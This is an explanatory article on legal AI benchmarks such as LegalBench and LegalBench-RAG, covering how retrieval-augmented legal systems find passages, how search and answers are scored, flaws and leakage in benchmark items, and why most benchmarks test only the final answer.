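# Legal AI benchmarks such as LegalBench, and why many leave document retrieval untested

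## How a legal AI system finds documents and answers from them

Legal AI systems answer questions about contracts, statutes and court decisions. Lawyers use them for research and document review, and people without a lawyer use them to learn their rights. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component (the retriever) finds passages in a collection of documents (the corpus), and then a language model (the generator) writes an answer from those passages.

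Researchers measure legal AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks for language models, and many similar tests score only the answer, often after giving the model the passage needed to answer the question. A model can do well on such a test and still be part of a product whose search would not have found that passage.

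### From a contract to an answer

*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) is a test of legal search over 714 documents totaling almost 80 million characters. One question is whether the Cologuard Promotion Agreement between Exact Sciences Corporation and Pfizer contains a right of first refusal, first offer or first negotiation. Such rights give one party a chance at a deal before outsiders. The answer is yes. The reference clause, which is the passage annotators marked as answering the question, runs from character 51,520 to character 52,804 of the file. It requires the two companies to negotiate exclusively and in good faith over commercial rights outside the United States once Pfizer gives notice.

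Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into chunks, the pieces that it will index and return. In the simplest scheme that Pipitone and Houir Alami tried, each chunk is 500 characters long and none overlap. This divides the corpus into roughly 160,000 chunks. Around the clause, the cuts fall at characters 51,500, 52,000, 52,500 and 53,000, which splits the clause across three chunks, with 480 characters in the first, 500 in the second and 304 in the third.

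Builders can reduce this problem by cutting at paragraph and sentence breaks, letting neighbouring chunks overlap, or making the chunks bigger. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used chunks of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an overlap of 120. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tried sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian court decisions and found that larger chunks generally did better. A chunk of 8,192 characters could hold the whole Pfizer clause, along with about 6,900 characters of other contract text.

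Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model converts the question, and the system looks for chunks whose lists, treated as arrows, point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The older alternative, BM25, ranks chunks by how often they contain the question's words, with more weight for rare words. Builders want more than word matching because of clauses like the one in the Pfizer contract, whose operative sentence contains the phrase "exclusive good faith negotiations" but not the words "first", "refusal" or "offer".

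The system keeps the k best chunks, where the builder chooses k. Often a reranker then reorders the candidates. An embedding model processes the question and each chunk separately, so the system can prepare the chunks in advance and compare thousands of them quickly. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, which is slower, so builders apply it only to a shortlist. Zhao and colleagues fetched four times k results (40 when k is 10), reranked them and kept the top k. Finally, the generator receives the question, the selected chunks and a set of instructions, and writes the answer.

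Pipitone and Houir Alami put the whole process into two lines:

$$\text{Retriever}(q, D) \rightarrow R_q$$

$$\text{LLM}_P(q, R_q) \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

The retriever takes the question *q* and the corpus *D* and returns a small set of passages, *R_q*. The generator, a large language model (LLM) given the instructions *P*, takes the question and those passages and returns an answer. Only the retriever uses the corpus, so if the Pfizer clause is not in *R_q*, it can influence the answer only through what the model learned in training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call answering with retrieved passages "open-book" and answering without them "closed-book". Some systems repeat these two steps. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that drafts an answer, adds the draft to the query and searches again, for three rounds.

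### Scoring the search

Suppose the retriever returns five chunks for the Pfizer question, and two of the three chunks containing the clause are in second and fifth place. Recall@k is the share of the marked material that appears in the first k results, so recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Precision@k is the share of the first k results that is marked material, so precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40. If the retriever returns ten chunks instead, and the remaining chunk with the clause is in ninth place, recall rises to 3/3 and precision drops to 3/10.

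Real systems show the same trade-off. In one set of runs by Pipitone and Houir Alami, averaged over four collections of contracts and privacy policies, recall rose from about 5% with one result to 62% with 64 results, while precision fell from about 6% to 1.5%. Raising k makes the clause more likely to reach the generator, but also adds more unrelated text around it. Precision is low partly because there are few relevant chunks to find. With only three marked chunks, no retriever could achieve a precision above 0.30 at ten results. The textbook section *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives this as a reason why precision@k averages badly across questions, since the number of relevant items varies between questions and affects the score.

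Neither measure depends on the order of results within the first k. A third one, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit to relevant items near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = Z \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{2^{R_m}-1}{\log_2(1+m)}$$

*R_m* is the relevance grade that annotators gave to the item at rank *m*, and *Z* scales the total so that a perfect ranking scores 1. If the marks are only yes or no, a marked chunk adds 1 to the total in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.39 in fifth. The five results above total 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect ranking, with the three marked chunks on top, would total 2.13, so nDCG@5 is 1.02 / 2.13 = 0.48. If the same two chunks came first and second, nDCG@5 would be 0.77, while recall and precision would stay the same.

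All three measures count any unmarked passage as a wrong result, which is correct only if annotators have marked every relevant passage. This completeness assumption is often reasonable for a clause in a named contract, but less so for case law, where several decisions may support the same point. Zhao and colleagues had legal experts review what their best systems returned for 30 questions, and the experts found that a fair number of the documents counted as wrong were relevant.

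### Right answers and supported answers

An answer is correct if it matches the law or the contract, and grounded if the retrieved passages support it. An answer can be one without the other. If the retriever returns a page from a different promotion agreement, one with no negotiation right, and the generator answers "no" based on that page, the answer is grounded but wrong. If the retriever returns nothing useful and the generator answers "yes" because the contract, a public securities filing, was in its training data, the answer is correct but ungrounded.

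"Grounded" also has a stricter sense among lawyers. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) follows the computer-science usage, in which an answer is grounded if the passages given to the model support it, whether or not those passages are relevant. Magesh and colleagues require valid references to legal sources that govern the question. In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so even a correct statement of law can be a hallucination. Below, groundedness has the computer-science sense unless a study defines it otherwise.

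Lawyers have practical reasons to care about the source as well as the answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that lawyers remain responsible for their research whatever tool they use. Courts enforce this responsibility. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities invented by AI, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A New Mexico court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

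Invented cases are easy to catch because a search for the citation finds nothing. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation that does not support the claim potentially more dangerous, because the lawyer can notice the problem only by opening the source, reading it and judging its authority. If an answer cites no source, the lawyer must redo the research from the start. Checking is slow even when sources are provided. The experts whom Zhao and colleagues employed needed more than an hour per question, on average, to check the documents that three search methods had returned.

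### Found or missed, right or wrong

For any question with a marked passage, the retriever either finds the passage or misses it, and the answer is either right or wrong. The Pfizer question therefore has four possible outcomes.

| Reference clause | Answer | Usual explanation | Score on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | "Yes" (right) | The generator drew the answer from the clause | Correct |
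| Found | "No" (wrong) | The generator misread the clause or passed over it | Incorrect |
| Missed | "Yes" (right) | Another passage, training data or a lucky guess supplied the answer | Correct |
| Missed | "No" (wrong) | The search failed and the generator had nothing to work from | Incorrect |

A score based only on answers has just two values, right or wrong, for these four cases. A system that found the clause and read it well gets the same score as one that missed the clause and reached "yes" some other way. A wrong answer also gets the same score whether the search or the reading failed.

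Legal AI systems often answer correctly without retrieving the passage marked as containing the answer. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with one marked passage in a corpus of 4,876. They tested a system with an OpenAI embedding model as the retriever and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator. (The two researchers founded Isaacus, a company that makes a competing embedding model.) The system answered 77 questions correctly, but the retriever found the marked passage for only 52, so at least 25 answers were correct without it. The retrieved text supported 96 of the 100 answers, so at least 21 of those 25 must have drawn on another passage that also held the answer, rather than on the model's memory. Butler and Butler acknowledge this possibility. A miss in the table therefore means that the retriever did not find the marked passage,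 but it may still have found the relevant law elsewhere.

Other experiments do show generators going beyond their passages. Das and colleagues split answers into single factual claims and checked each one against the retrieved text. When GPT-5 answered questions on the EU's data protection regulation from passages selected by an embedding model, 8.6% of its claims were correct but had no support in those passages. Outside law, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information for a definite answer. When it did not, leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. This still happened after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without documents, which suggests that partial evidence combined with knowledge from training is often enough.

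Answering from memory is riskier for legal questions than for trivia, because statutes change and the training data may hold the old text. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a model that was asked to reproduce Article 14 of China's Consumer Rights Protection Law. With retrieval it gave the current version, but without retrieval it gave an older one that lacked the present clause on personal information. When asked for Article 36 of another statute, the model without retrieval produced Article 32. A system with this weakness would still get full marks on a benchmark made up of settled, well-known law.

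Wrong answers also need to be separated by whether retrieval or generation caused them. Joren and colleagues found that models erred on a noticeable share of questions even when the retrieved text was sufficient, so better search would not have prevented these errors. Das and colleagues report that incorrect claims came mostly from relevant chunks, which they attribute to generators misinterpreting or over-generalising them. Their figures may overstate misreading, because the scoring counts a claim as incorrect whenever the reference answer does not support it, even if the claim is a true but superfluous detail from the right article.

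Who has to fix the system depends on whether the search failed or the model misread what it found. A failed search requires work on the corpus, chunking or ranking, while a misreading requires a different model or better instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that different people do these jobs with different tools, and that calling both failures "hallucination" hides which of them should start.

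### Three designs for a test

A benchmark builder can supply the text, test only the search, or test the whole system. If the builder supplies the text, as in LegalBench, a wrong answer reflects a failure of reading or reasoning, not search. A test of retrieval alone, such as LegalBench-RAG, detects failed searches by comparing the returned passages with those marked as relevant, but it doesn't test what a generator would do with the results. A test of the whole system provides only a question and a corpus, and can catch either kind of failure. To tell them apart, the builder must also record which passages the retriever returned and know which ones it should have returned.

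## LegalBench and other tests that give the model the text

LegalBench consists of 162 legal tasks in English. Guha, Ho and colleagues published an initial 44 tasks in *LegalBench* (2022) and asked lawyers and computer scientists to add more. A year later, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues released the full set, which draws on 36 datasets, in a longer paper also titled *LegalBench* (2023). The project page lists 40 contributors, including law professors, practitioners and research labs.

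Contributors submitted tasks that they considered "interesting" or "useful". An interesting task requires a kind of reasoning that the contributor thought worth measuring, and is often a law school exercise. A useful task resembles work that someone might give a model, such as contract review. Each task is a set of inputs with expected outputs, such as several hundred contract clauses, each labeled yes or no. The smallest tasks have 50 items, and the average is 563.

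### Six kinds of legal reasoning

American law students learn to work through a problem in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Guha and colleagues illustrate them with BusinessMart, an invented company that faces a lawsuit in a US federal court. BusinessMart makes most of its sales in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The issue is where it has its "principal place of business". The rule comes from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which defines this as the place where a company's senior officers direct its activities. BusinessMart's chief executive and board work in California, so applying the rule leads to the conclusion that its principal place of business is there.

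Four of LegalBench's categories correspond to these steps. The other two cover skills that lawyers need but that do not fit the scheme.

| Kind of reasoning | What the model has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether a set of facts raises a certain area of law | 17 |
| Rule-recall | State a legal rule or answer a question about what the law is | 5 |
| Rule-application | Explain how a rule applies to a set of facts | 12 |
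| Rule-conclusion | Give the outcome under the rule, without explanation | The same 12 |
| Interpretation | Classify a legal text, extract something from it or answer a question about it | 118 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Recognise what a passage does in a legal argument | 10 |

Each task tests one kind of reasoning separately, whereas a lawyer or exam candidate has to take one set of facts through all four steps. A model could apply the *Hertz* rule perfectly when given it and still fail to identify *Hertz* as the case to look for. Legal search tools are supposed to help with that step, but only five of the 162 tasks cover it.

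Interpretation makes up almost three quarters of the benchmark, mainly because Guha and colleagues adapted several existing collections of annotated contracts. One of these, CUAD, consists of 500 contracts, some over a hundred pages long, with up to 41 types of clause marked. It was designed to test whether a model could find the marked clauses in a whole contract. Guha and colleagues removed that search by giving the model individual clauses. For each of 38 clause types, they collected the marked clauses, added an equal number drawn at random from other types, and made a yes/no question about each one. The average text length in these 38 tasks ranges from 42 to 100 words. Models in 2022 could take in only a few pages at a time, so they could not be given whole contracts.

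Selecting the text in advance can also change what counts as a right answer. Three tasks require the model to name the parties in securities lawsuits. A program made the excerpts by copying up to 2,000 characters of each complaint after the heading "Parties". Some complaints name the plaintiff before that heading, so the excerpt omits the name and the expected answer is "Not named", as in a suit against Catalyst, a Florida drug company. A model earns full marks for answering that no plaintiff is named, but a lawyer with the same question would need a system that also searched the earlier part of the complaint.

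### Three items

The items below come from three different tasks, with the wording slightly shortened.

| Task | What the model receives | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | The hearsay rule, and this problem: the issue is whether Gerald was alive immediately after Kathryn attacked him, and the evidence is Gerald's statement, "I was attacked by Kathryn." Is it hearsay? | No |
| Contract clause | A clause: if the licensee has exercised "such right", the closing takes place at its offices, on the date in the Offering Notice or 90 days after it gave notice, whichever is later. Does the clause grant a right of first refusal, first offer or first negotiation? | Yes |
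| Rule-recall | "Under which statute are patentable subject matter requirements codified?" | 35 USC 101 |

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers in order to prove that what it asserts is true. Gerald's words show that he was alive because he spoke them, whoever attacked him, so they are not hearsay. The model has the rule and the facts and only needs to reason. (The task leaves out the many exceptions under which courts admit hearsay.)

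The second item tests the same legal question as the one about the Pfizer contract, but the model is given the relevant clause instead of having to find it in a corpus of 160,000 chunks. The clause is an odd choice because it mentions "such right" without explaining what the right is. The provision that grants the right must be elsewhere in the contract, so the model has to guess what it is from the mentions of an offering notice and a closing. If a retriever returned only this clause, a lawyer would still want to see that provision.

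The third item comes with no legal text, so LegalBench does not always provide the context. The item's task has 50 questions on rules that first-year law students typically learn, and the model must answer them from memory, whereas a research tool would look up the statute. LegalBench therefore tests models with and without the relevant passage, but it never tests whether they can find it, because its datasets come with no corpus to search.

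A few other tasks resemble parts of a search. In one, the model decides whether an excerpt from a phone app's privacy policy is relevant to a question about the policy. Guha and colleagues suggest using this task to test systems that split long policies into chunks and filter out the irrelevant ones. Relevant and irrelevant excerpts are about equally common in the task (5,449 and 5,474), whereas in a real search nearly every chunk is irrelevant. A model that is right 90% of the time on both kinds would score 90% on the task. Given a policy with 100 chunks, two of them relevant, it would keep on average 1.8 relevant chunks and 9.8 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 16%.

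Another task, SCALR, has 571 questions that the US Supreme Court agreed to decide. Each comes with five one-sentence summaries of rulings, and the model picks the one that answers the question. The four wrong summaries are those whose wording most resembles the question. The task is similar to reranking a shortlist, except that the right answer is always on the list.

Guha and colleagues describe a third task as a form of "law search". They took 55 sentences from federal appeals court opinions, each citing one earlier case, and the model has to name that case. A lawyer would search a database for it, but the model has only the sentence, so the task measures how much case law the model remembers.

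### Prompts and grading

Guha and colleagues wrote the instructions for each task by hand and added zero to eight solved examples, depending on how long the texts were. All models received the same prompts, except for some format changes for Claude. For most tasks, a program checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the expected label, and the score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. If 90 of a task's 100 items have the answer "yes" and the rest "no", a model that always answers "yes" has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

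Some tasks are scored differently. When the model calculates someone's tax, an answer within 10% of the true amount counts as correct. For open-ended answers, LegalBench's *Task organization* page refers human markers to a gradebook. In the original study, a person with legal training marked the answers to rule-recall questions and the explanations in rule-application tasks. The marker gave each explanation one mark for containing no errors and another for containing analysis. For example, if the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods, governs the sale of a bike, an answer that repeats the rule and gives the right outcome earns the first mark. To earn the second, it must also point out that a bike is a good.

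These marks do not depend on whether the model cites or has a source. Even when the prompt supplies the law, a correct answer does not prove that the model used it. Guha and colleagues tested this on a small scale with GPT-3.5. One version of their prompt explained the legal rule, and the other only named it, as in "determine whether there is diversity jurisdiction". The explanation helped considerably on some tasks, including the UCC and trademark classification tasks. On others, the model did about as well without it, or better. They suggest one possible reason is that the training data covers some rules more thoroughly than others. When a rule is well covered, an item that supplies its text may still test the model's memory.

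### Scores in 2023 and 2026

Guha and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2023. They had tested 20 models. The three commercial ones scored as follows, in percent:

| Kind of reasoning | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
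| Interpretation | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

GPT-4 scored highest on tasks that supplied the rule and lowest on tasks that required recalling the law. The 31-point difference is only weak evidence that supplying the text makes a task much easier, because the two categories also differ in subject and difficulty.

Scores varied widely within each category. All three models scored at least 88% on the CUAD clauses, but GPT-4 scored only 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements, which involve longer texts and more options. On the hearsay task, GPT-4 got every item right when the evidence was conduct that communicated nothing, but only 45% of items like the one about Gerald.

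These models are long out of date. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on October 1, 2026, compares 149 models. Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 86.02%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, has 84.32%, only about four points below the best score. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 is slightly below GPT-5, and Grok 4.7 is almost two points below Grok 4.6. Price also makes little difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scores 84.07% at a thirty-third of Claude Fable 5's input price and a twentieth of its output price.

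Differences this small mean very little to someone choosing a model, partly because a single LegalBench score depends on how the tasks are weighted. In the 2023 results, Claude-1 beats GPT-3.5 by 66.3% to 64.9% if each of the five categories in the table above counts equally. If each task counts equally, the 118 interpretation tasks dominate, and GPT-3.5 wins by 70.6% to 67.1%. The choice of average moves the gap by about five points. Fable 5 leads GPT-5 by only 2.5 points, so a buyer would need to know which tasks went into the score and how they were weighted.

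The lead may also come from tasks the buyer does not care about. Sixteen of the issue-spotting tasks use posts from a Reddit forum on legal advice. If all tasks count equally, a model that scored 25 points higher on these 16 and tied on all the others would lead by 2.5 points overall. That lead would not help a law firm that reviews merger agreements.

Many of the individual tasks are also small. The hearsay test has 95 items, so each item is worth about one percentage point. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error from the choice of items alone is between six and seven points in either direction.

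Scores also depend on the prompt. When Guha and colleagues changed only the solved examples in the prompt, one small open model's score on a task about overruled cases varied by more than 20 points. Rewriting instructions in plain language raised GPT-3.5's score by up to 21 points on some tasks and lowered it on another. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a different prompt could plausibly close a gap of two points. The leaderboard is good enough to rule out a weak model, but a firm choosing between strong ones would learn more by testing them on its own documents, as Guha and colleagues also recommend.

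### What the missing points consist of

The best model still loses 11 points. Some of this must be real mistakes, but some may come from faulty items, where the expected answer is wrong or the question has no proper answer. When they published the benchmark, Guha and colleagues knew of no errors beyond stray characters from scanned documents, and they promised to post corrections. However, several of the examples that they print in the paper look faulty:

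- In the hardest task on diversity jurisdiction, the plaintiffs sue two people, and the model needs to know which state each one is from. In both printed examples, the text gives one defendant's home state twice and leaves out the other defendant's.
- A yes/no task on citizenship law includes the question of which residence conditions Denmark sets for acquiring citizenship. The expected answer is "Yes".
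- The example of a clause that leaves a company's liability unlimited appears to do the opposite. It frees the company from responsibility for lost data.
- One task is to label paragraphs of court decisions by their function. A paragraph in which police watch a drug deal, arrest a man and find a loaded pistol has the label "Issue", although "Facts" would seem to fit better.

A few printed examples out of roughly 91,000 items cannot show how common such errors are, but they mean that a model would have to give some wrong answers to get a perfect score.

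The answers to other items depend on who is asked or when. The citizenship answers describe the law in 2020, so a model with more recent knowledge could lose points for correctly stating current law. In a task on insurance policies, the expected answer reflects what a group of crowd workers thought the policy covered. This is useful for studying how ordinary people read policies, but a court might read the same policy differently.

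Researchers have found similar problems in benchmarks outside law. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items, which people then check by hand. Bad labels repeatedly came from the procedure that generated the items, mistakes carried over from an older dataset, or questions with no single best answer. LegalBench is exposed to all three problems. The answers to its insurance and citizenship tasks are open to dispute, and 101 of its 162 tasks reuse datasets that others had published, along with any mistakes in them.

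The procedure for the CUAD tasks also risks mislabelling some clauses. The "no" items are clauses of other types, but a clause can belong to several types. For instance, the printed example of an irrevocable licence is plainly also a grant of a licence. If the random draw picked it as a "no" item for the task on licence grants, the expected answer would be wrong. The builders could have prevented this by excluding clauses that carry both labels, but their description does not mention this.

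Leakage, by contrast, raises scores. Besides the 101 reused tasks, 29 were already online before LegalBench came out, so 32 were new to the web in 2023. Guha and colleagues warned at the time that commercial models might have been trained on some of the tasks. Since then, anyone has been able to download all the tasks and their answers. The task on naming cited cases used opinions from 2023 because most models of the time had no training data from that year, but that precaution no longer helps. A model that had memorised the answers would also reproduce the wrong ones, so a score very close to 100% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

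The text given to the model can also contain the answer, so that the model only has to spot it. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines this problem in benchmarks that take their labels from the records courts publish with their decisions. It recommends two checks: a simple keyword search without any model, and a second run with the label names removed from the text. These checks would be informative for a LegalBench task in which the model reads an excerpt from a Canadian tax court decision and reports whether the appeal succeeded. Typical excerpts state outright that the appeal "is dismissed" or "is allowed in part". Guha and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the task as data collection of the kind that first-year research assistants do, but LegalBench classifies it as "rhetorical understanding", a name that suggests something harder.

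### Is it mostly simple classification?

Butler and Butler object to LegalBench as a whole. They consider most of its data "low-value, relatively trivial text classification and sentiment analysis tasks" with yes or no answers, and argue that it does not test the reasoning it is meant to test. One of their examples is a CUAD question about whether a clause grants a licence to a company and its affiliates. They make the same criticism of LegalBench-RAG, which uses questions of this kind.

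The criticism of LegalBench's format is correct. Of the 162 tasks, 112 have two possible answers, 35 are multiple choice, and only seven require the model to write freely. The word "trivial" fits the CUAD tasks, which were already close to solved in 2023, but not the questions on merger agreements, which GPT-4 got wrong more often than right. The mention of "sentiment analysis" seems to be a mistake, because Guha and colleagues compare their tasks with nine standard types of language test, and sentiment analysis is not one of them.

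LegalBench's stated aims answer part of the objection. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are easy for lawyers and have no practical use. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone would use a model to work out diversity jurisdiction, but they include the task because it is a clear measure of progress in multi-step reasoning. They defend the yes/no questions about contract clauses as practically useful, because reviewing contracts takes up a great deal of lawyers' time and many people cannot afford to pay for it.

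In practice, a lawyer who needs to classify a 60-word clause starts with the whole contract, and much of the paid work is finding the clause. Guha and colleagues list the lack of long documents among LegalBench's limitations. They also write that the benchmark offers "only a preliminary understanding" of a model's performance, and that using it as the sole justification for deploying a product could cause harm. LegalBench is a reasonable test of whether a model can read short legal texts, and the best models now mostly can. Its score is misleading as evidence about a research product, which also has to find the right text.

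### LexGLUE, LawBench and law exams

Other well-known legal benchmarks do not test search either, though they differ from LegalBench in what they supply. LexGLUE (2022) is a collection of English-language tasks from before chatbots. It gives the model a text, such as the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights, and scores the labels the model assigns, such as the articles of the human rights convention at stake. It was designed for models that first train on many labelled examples, whereas LegalBench provides only a handful per task.

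LawBench (2023) covers Chinese law and sorts its tasks into memorising, understanding and applying legal knowledge. The memorising tasks work like LegalBench's rule-recall questions. In one, the model gets an article's number and has to recite its text. The understanding and applying tasks usually give the model a document or the facts of a case. All three groups are scored on the model's answer.

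LEXam (2025) uses questions from law school exams, some multiple choice and some requiring a long written answer, which another language model grades against a reference answer. This comes closer to legal work than labelling clauses, because the model has to spot the issues and build an argument. The questions supply the facts, but the model can't look up the law and has to rely on memory, like a student in a closed-book exam. Guha and colleagues also thought that professional exams such as the bar exam do not always represent what people would use a model for.

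Butler and Butler object that exam questions with one fixed answer cannot reveal when a model's answer is correct but ungrounded. They make this point about BarExamQA, a multiple-choice dataset from Stanford's RegLab, although they consider it much more challenging than LegalBench.

They are harsher about Humanity's Last Exam, which cost at least $500,000 to develop and contains very difficult questions from many academic subjects. They reviewed its legal questions and judged most of them inappropriate, badly framed or wrongly labelled. In one question, which they print in full, two brothers, Tommy and James, divide land into Lot A and Lot B. After Tommy's death, his estate corrects his deed from Lot A to Lot B. James never makes the matching correction to his own deed, which also says Lot B. The question is who owns which lot, and the official answer is that Tommy owns both.

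Butler and Butler point out that the question omits the land's location, although property rules differ from place to place. They also argue that the answer is almost certainly wrong, since the estate corrected Tommy's deed precisely because Lot A was not his. Both objections are convincing for this question, but Butler and Butler do not report how many questions they reviewed or how many faults they found, so it is hard to tell how much of the legal subset has such problems.

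## Why benchmark builders score only the answer

Builders of legal benchmarks often discuss their aims, budgets and available data, but seldom explain why they left out document retrieval. Their papers document some likely reasons, such as the cost of grading. Other reasons are inferences from the benchmarks' design, such as that supplying the text serves as an experimental control.

### The aim was to test reasoning

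When Guha and colleagues proposed LegalBench in 2022, their first question was which types of legal reasoning, if any, a model could perform. They may have supplied the text to hold it constant. This is an inference, but it would be a sound reason. Suppose two models use different search tools, and one gets 80% of questions right and the other 70%. Either the models or the tools could explain the gap. If both models receive the same clause, the search tools can't explain a gap.

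Guha and colleagues say they used short texts because models in 2022 could read only a limited amount. By 2023 they had noted that this limit was lifting, and they hoped to add longer documents. The limit has since lifted, but *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) still evaluates only the finished response. It no longer divides answers into right and wrong, because lawyers often disagree about quality. Instead, several attorneys compare responses in pairs, and their preferences produce a ranking.

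### Builders reused existing data

Many benchmarks take their format from existing data. *There is no free benchmark*, a 2026 paper by Guha, Zhang and colleagues on who should test legal AI, says that academics often save money by repurposing data, sharing the work among contributors or keeping the benchmark very small. CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset, repurposes the short summaries that American judges often add when they cite a case. Its builders wrote a program to extract these summaries, so they didn't have to pay lawyers for labels. Given a passage, the model picks the summary that best supports it from a short list instead of searching a corpus.

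This reason is weaker for the CUAD contracts, which came with the clauses already marked. LegalBench extracted the clauses to test whether models could tell one type from another. LegalBench-RAG later traced them back to their original documents, so the locations were available, and leaving them out was a decision about what to measure.

### Machines can grade short answers

The best-documented reason is that written answers are hard to grade. A program can check "yes" or "B" against an answer key, but two correct paragraphs may share hardly any words. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) gives this difficulty as the reason most legal benchmarks use multiple choice or classification. It reports that crowd workers who grade general-knowledge answers cost $15–30 an hour, while lawyers can charge clients more than $1,000.

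If a grader needs six minutes per answer, grading 500 answers takes 50 hours, which costs at most $1,500 with crowd workers and $50,000 at the lawyers' rate. Each new model adds the same cost again. Free text can also be graded automatically, but older formulas measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and their scores often bear no relation to human judgments. Grades from language models match human judgments more often, but they tend to favour longer answers and answers written by the same model.

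Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) say in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* that they restricted answer formats so that a program could grade the answers. One of their two datasets, Housing Statute QA, comes from a database on eviction law that included free-text and multiple-choice questions. They kept only yes/no questions, and made more of them by turning each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate yes/no question.

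However, the same dataset links each of these questions to the statutes that support the answer, and Zheng and colleagues use those links to score search. Once someone has marked the right passages, a program can score a search as easily as a yes-or-no answer. Easy grading therefore explains why benchmark answers are short, but not why so many benchmarks leave out search.

### Marking passages takes paid experts

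In *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, Guha and colleagues call hiring lawyers to annotate data "almost always economically prohibitive", and cite an estimate of over $2 million for CUAD. They are writing about annotation in general, but applying the point to reference passages takes only a small inference, since an annotator who has to find the supporting passage does more work than one who only picks an answer.

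Zheng and colleagues took about six months to annotate their bar exam dataset, which pairs questions with supporting passages. For their housing questions, they could reuse citations that legal researchers had already recorded, and match them to statutes on the website Justia. This produced 6,853 questions with both an answer and a marked statute. For another 9,297 questions, they had an answer but could not identify the statute, perhaps partly because Justia's collection has gaps. Those questions can test only answers because the link to the source is missing, not because anyone decided against testing search.

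Marking is not always expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid law students and a paralegal 20 Canadian dollars an hour to write reference answers based on court decisions. A batch of eight questions took two to three hours, so wages for the 532 questions in the final benchmark come to roughly 2,700 to 4,000 Canadian dollars. But these cheaper marks cover whole decisions rather than passages, and the experts' review showed that they were incomplete.

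### Databases, client questions and products are closed

A benchmark that tests retrieval needs a corpus that other researchers can use. In the United States, a few legal search companies control comprehensive access to cases, statutes and regulations. Guha and colleagues write in *There is no free benchmark*, "The law may be public in principle, but access is private in practice." Builders can work with partial collections, as Zheng and colleagues did with Justia. Zhao and colleagues combined a public collection of Canadian decisions with one from a private company.

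Realistic questions are also hard to get, because confidentiality rules protect what clients ask their lawyers. Zhao and colleagues could not obtain real queries for privacy reasons, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions based on court decisions. But this problem affects tests of answers as much as tests of search, so it cannot explain why builders prefer to test answers.

Outside testers may also score only the answer when a commercial product hides its search results. This is an inference. Guha and colleagues report that most legal AI systems are open only to institutional customers such as law firms, and that academics cannot easily test them independently, but they do not discuss whether products show users what their searches returned. If a product displays only the sources it cites, a tester can check those but cannot tell whether the search also found the right passage and the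 generator ignored it. Without the full list of results, the tester cannot calculate recall.

### The case for scoring answers

Benchmark builders would have good reasons to score answers even if money and access were no problem. A tenant who asks whether a landlord can evict them without notice will act on the answer. If it is wrong, finding the right statute in the search does not help the tenant. An answer score also counts search errors only to the extent that they affect the answer. If the generator reaches the right answer from a poor set of passages, the user has lost little, at least on that question.

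Case law strengthens the argument. Zheng and colleagues point out that courts restate common rules many times, so many passages may help with the same question. They argue that answer quality is then useful evidence of how well the search worked. Zhao and colleagues add that even lawyers would not read every relevant case before answering. If the search is scored against a fixed list, a system loses marks for finding an equally good decision that isn't on it.

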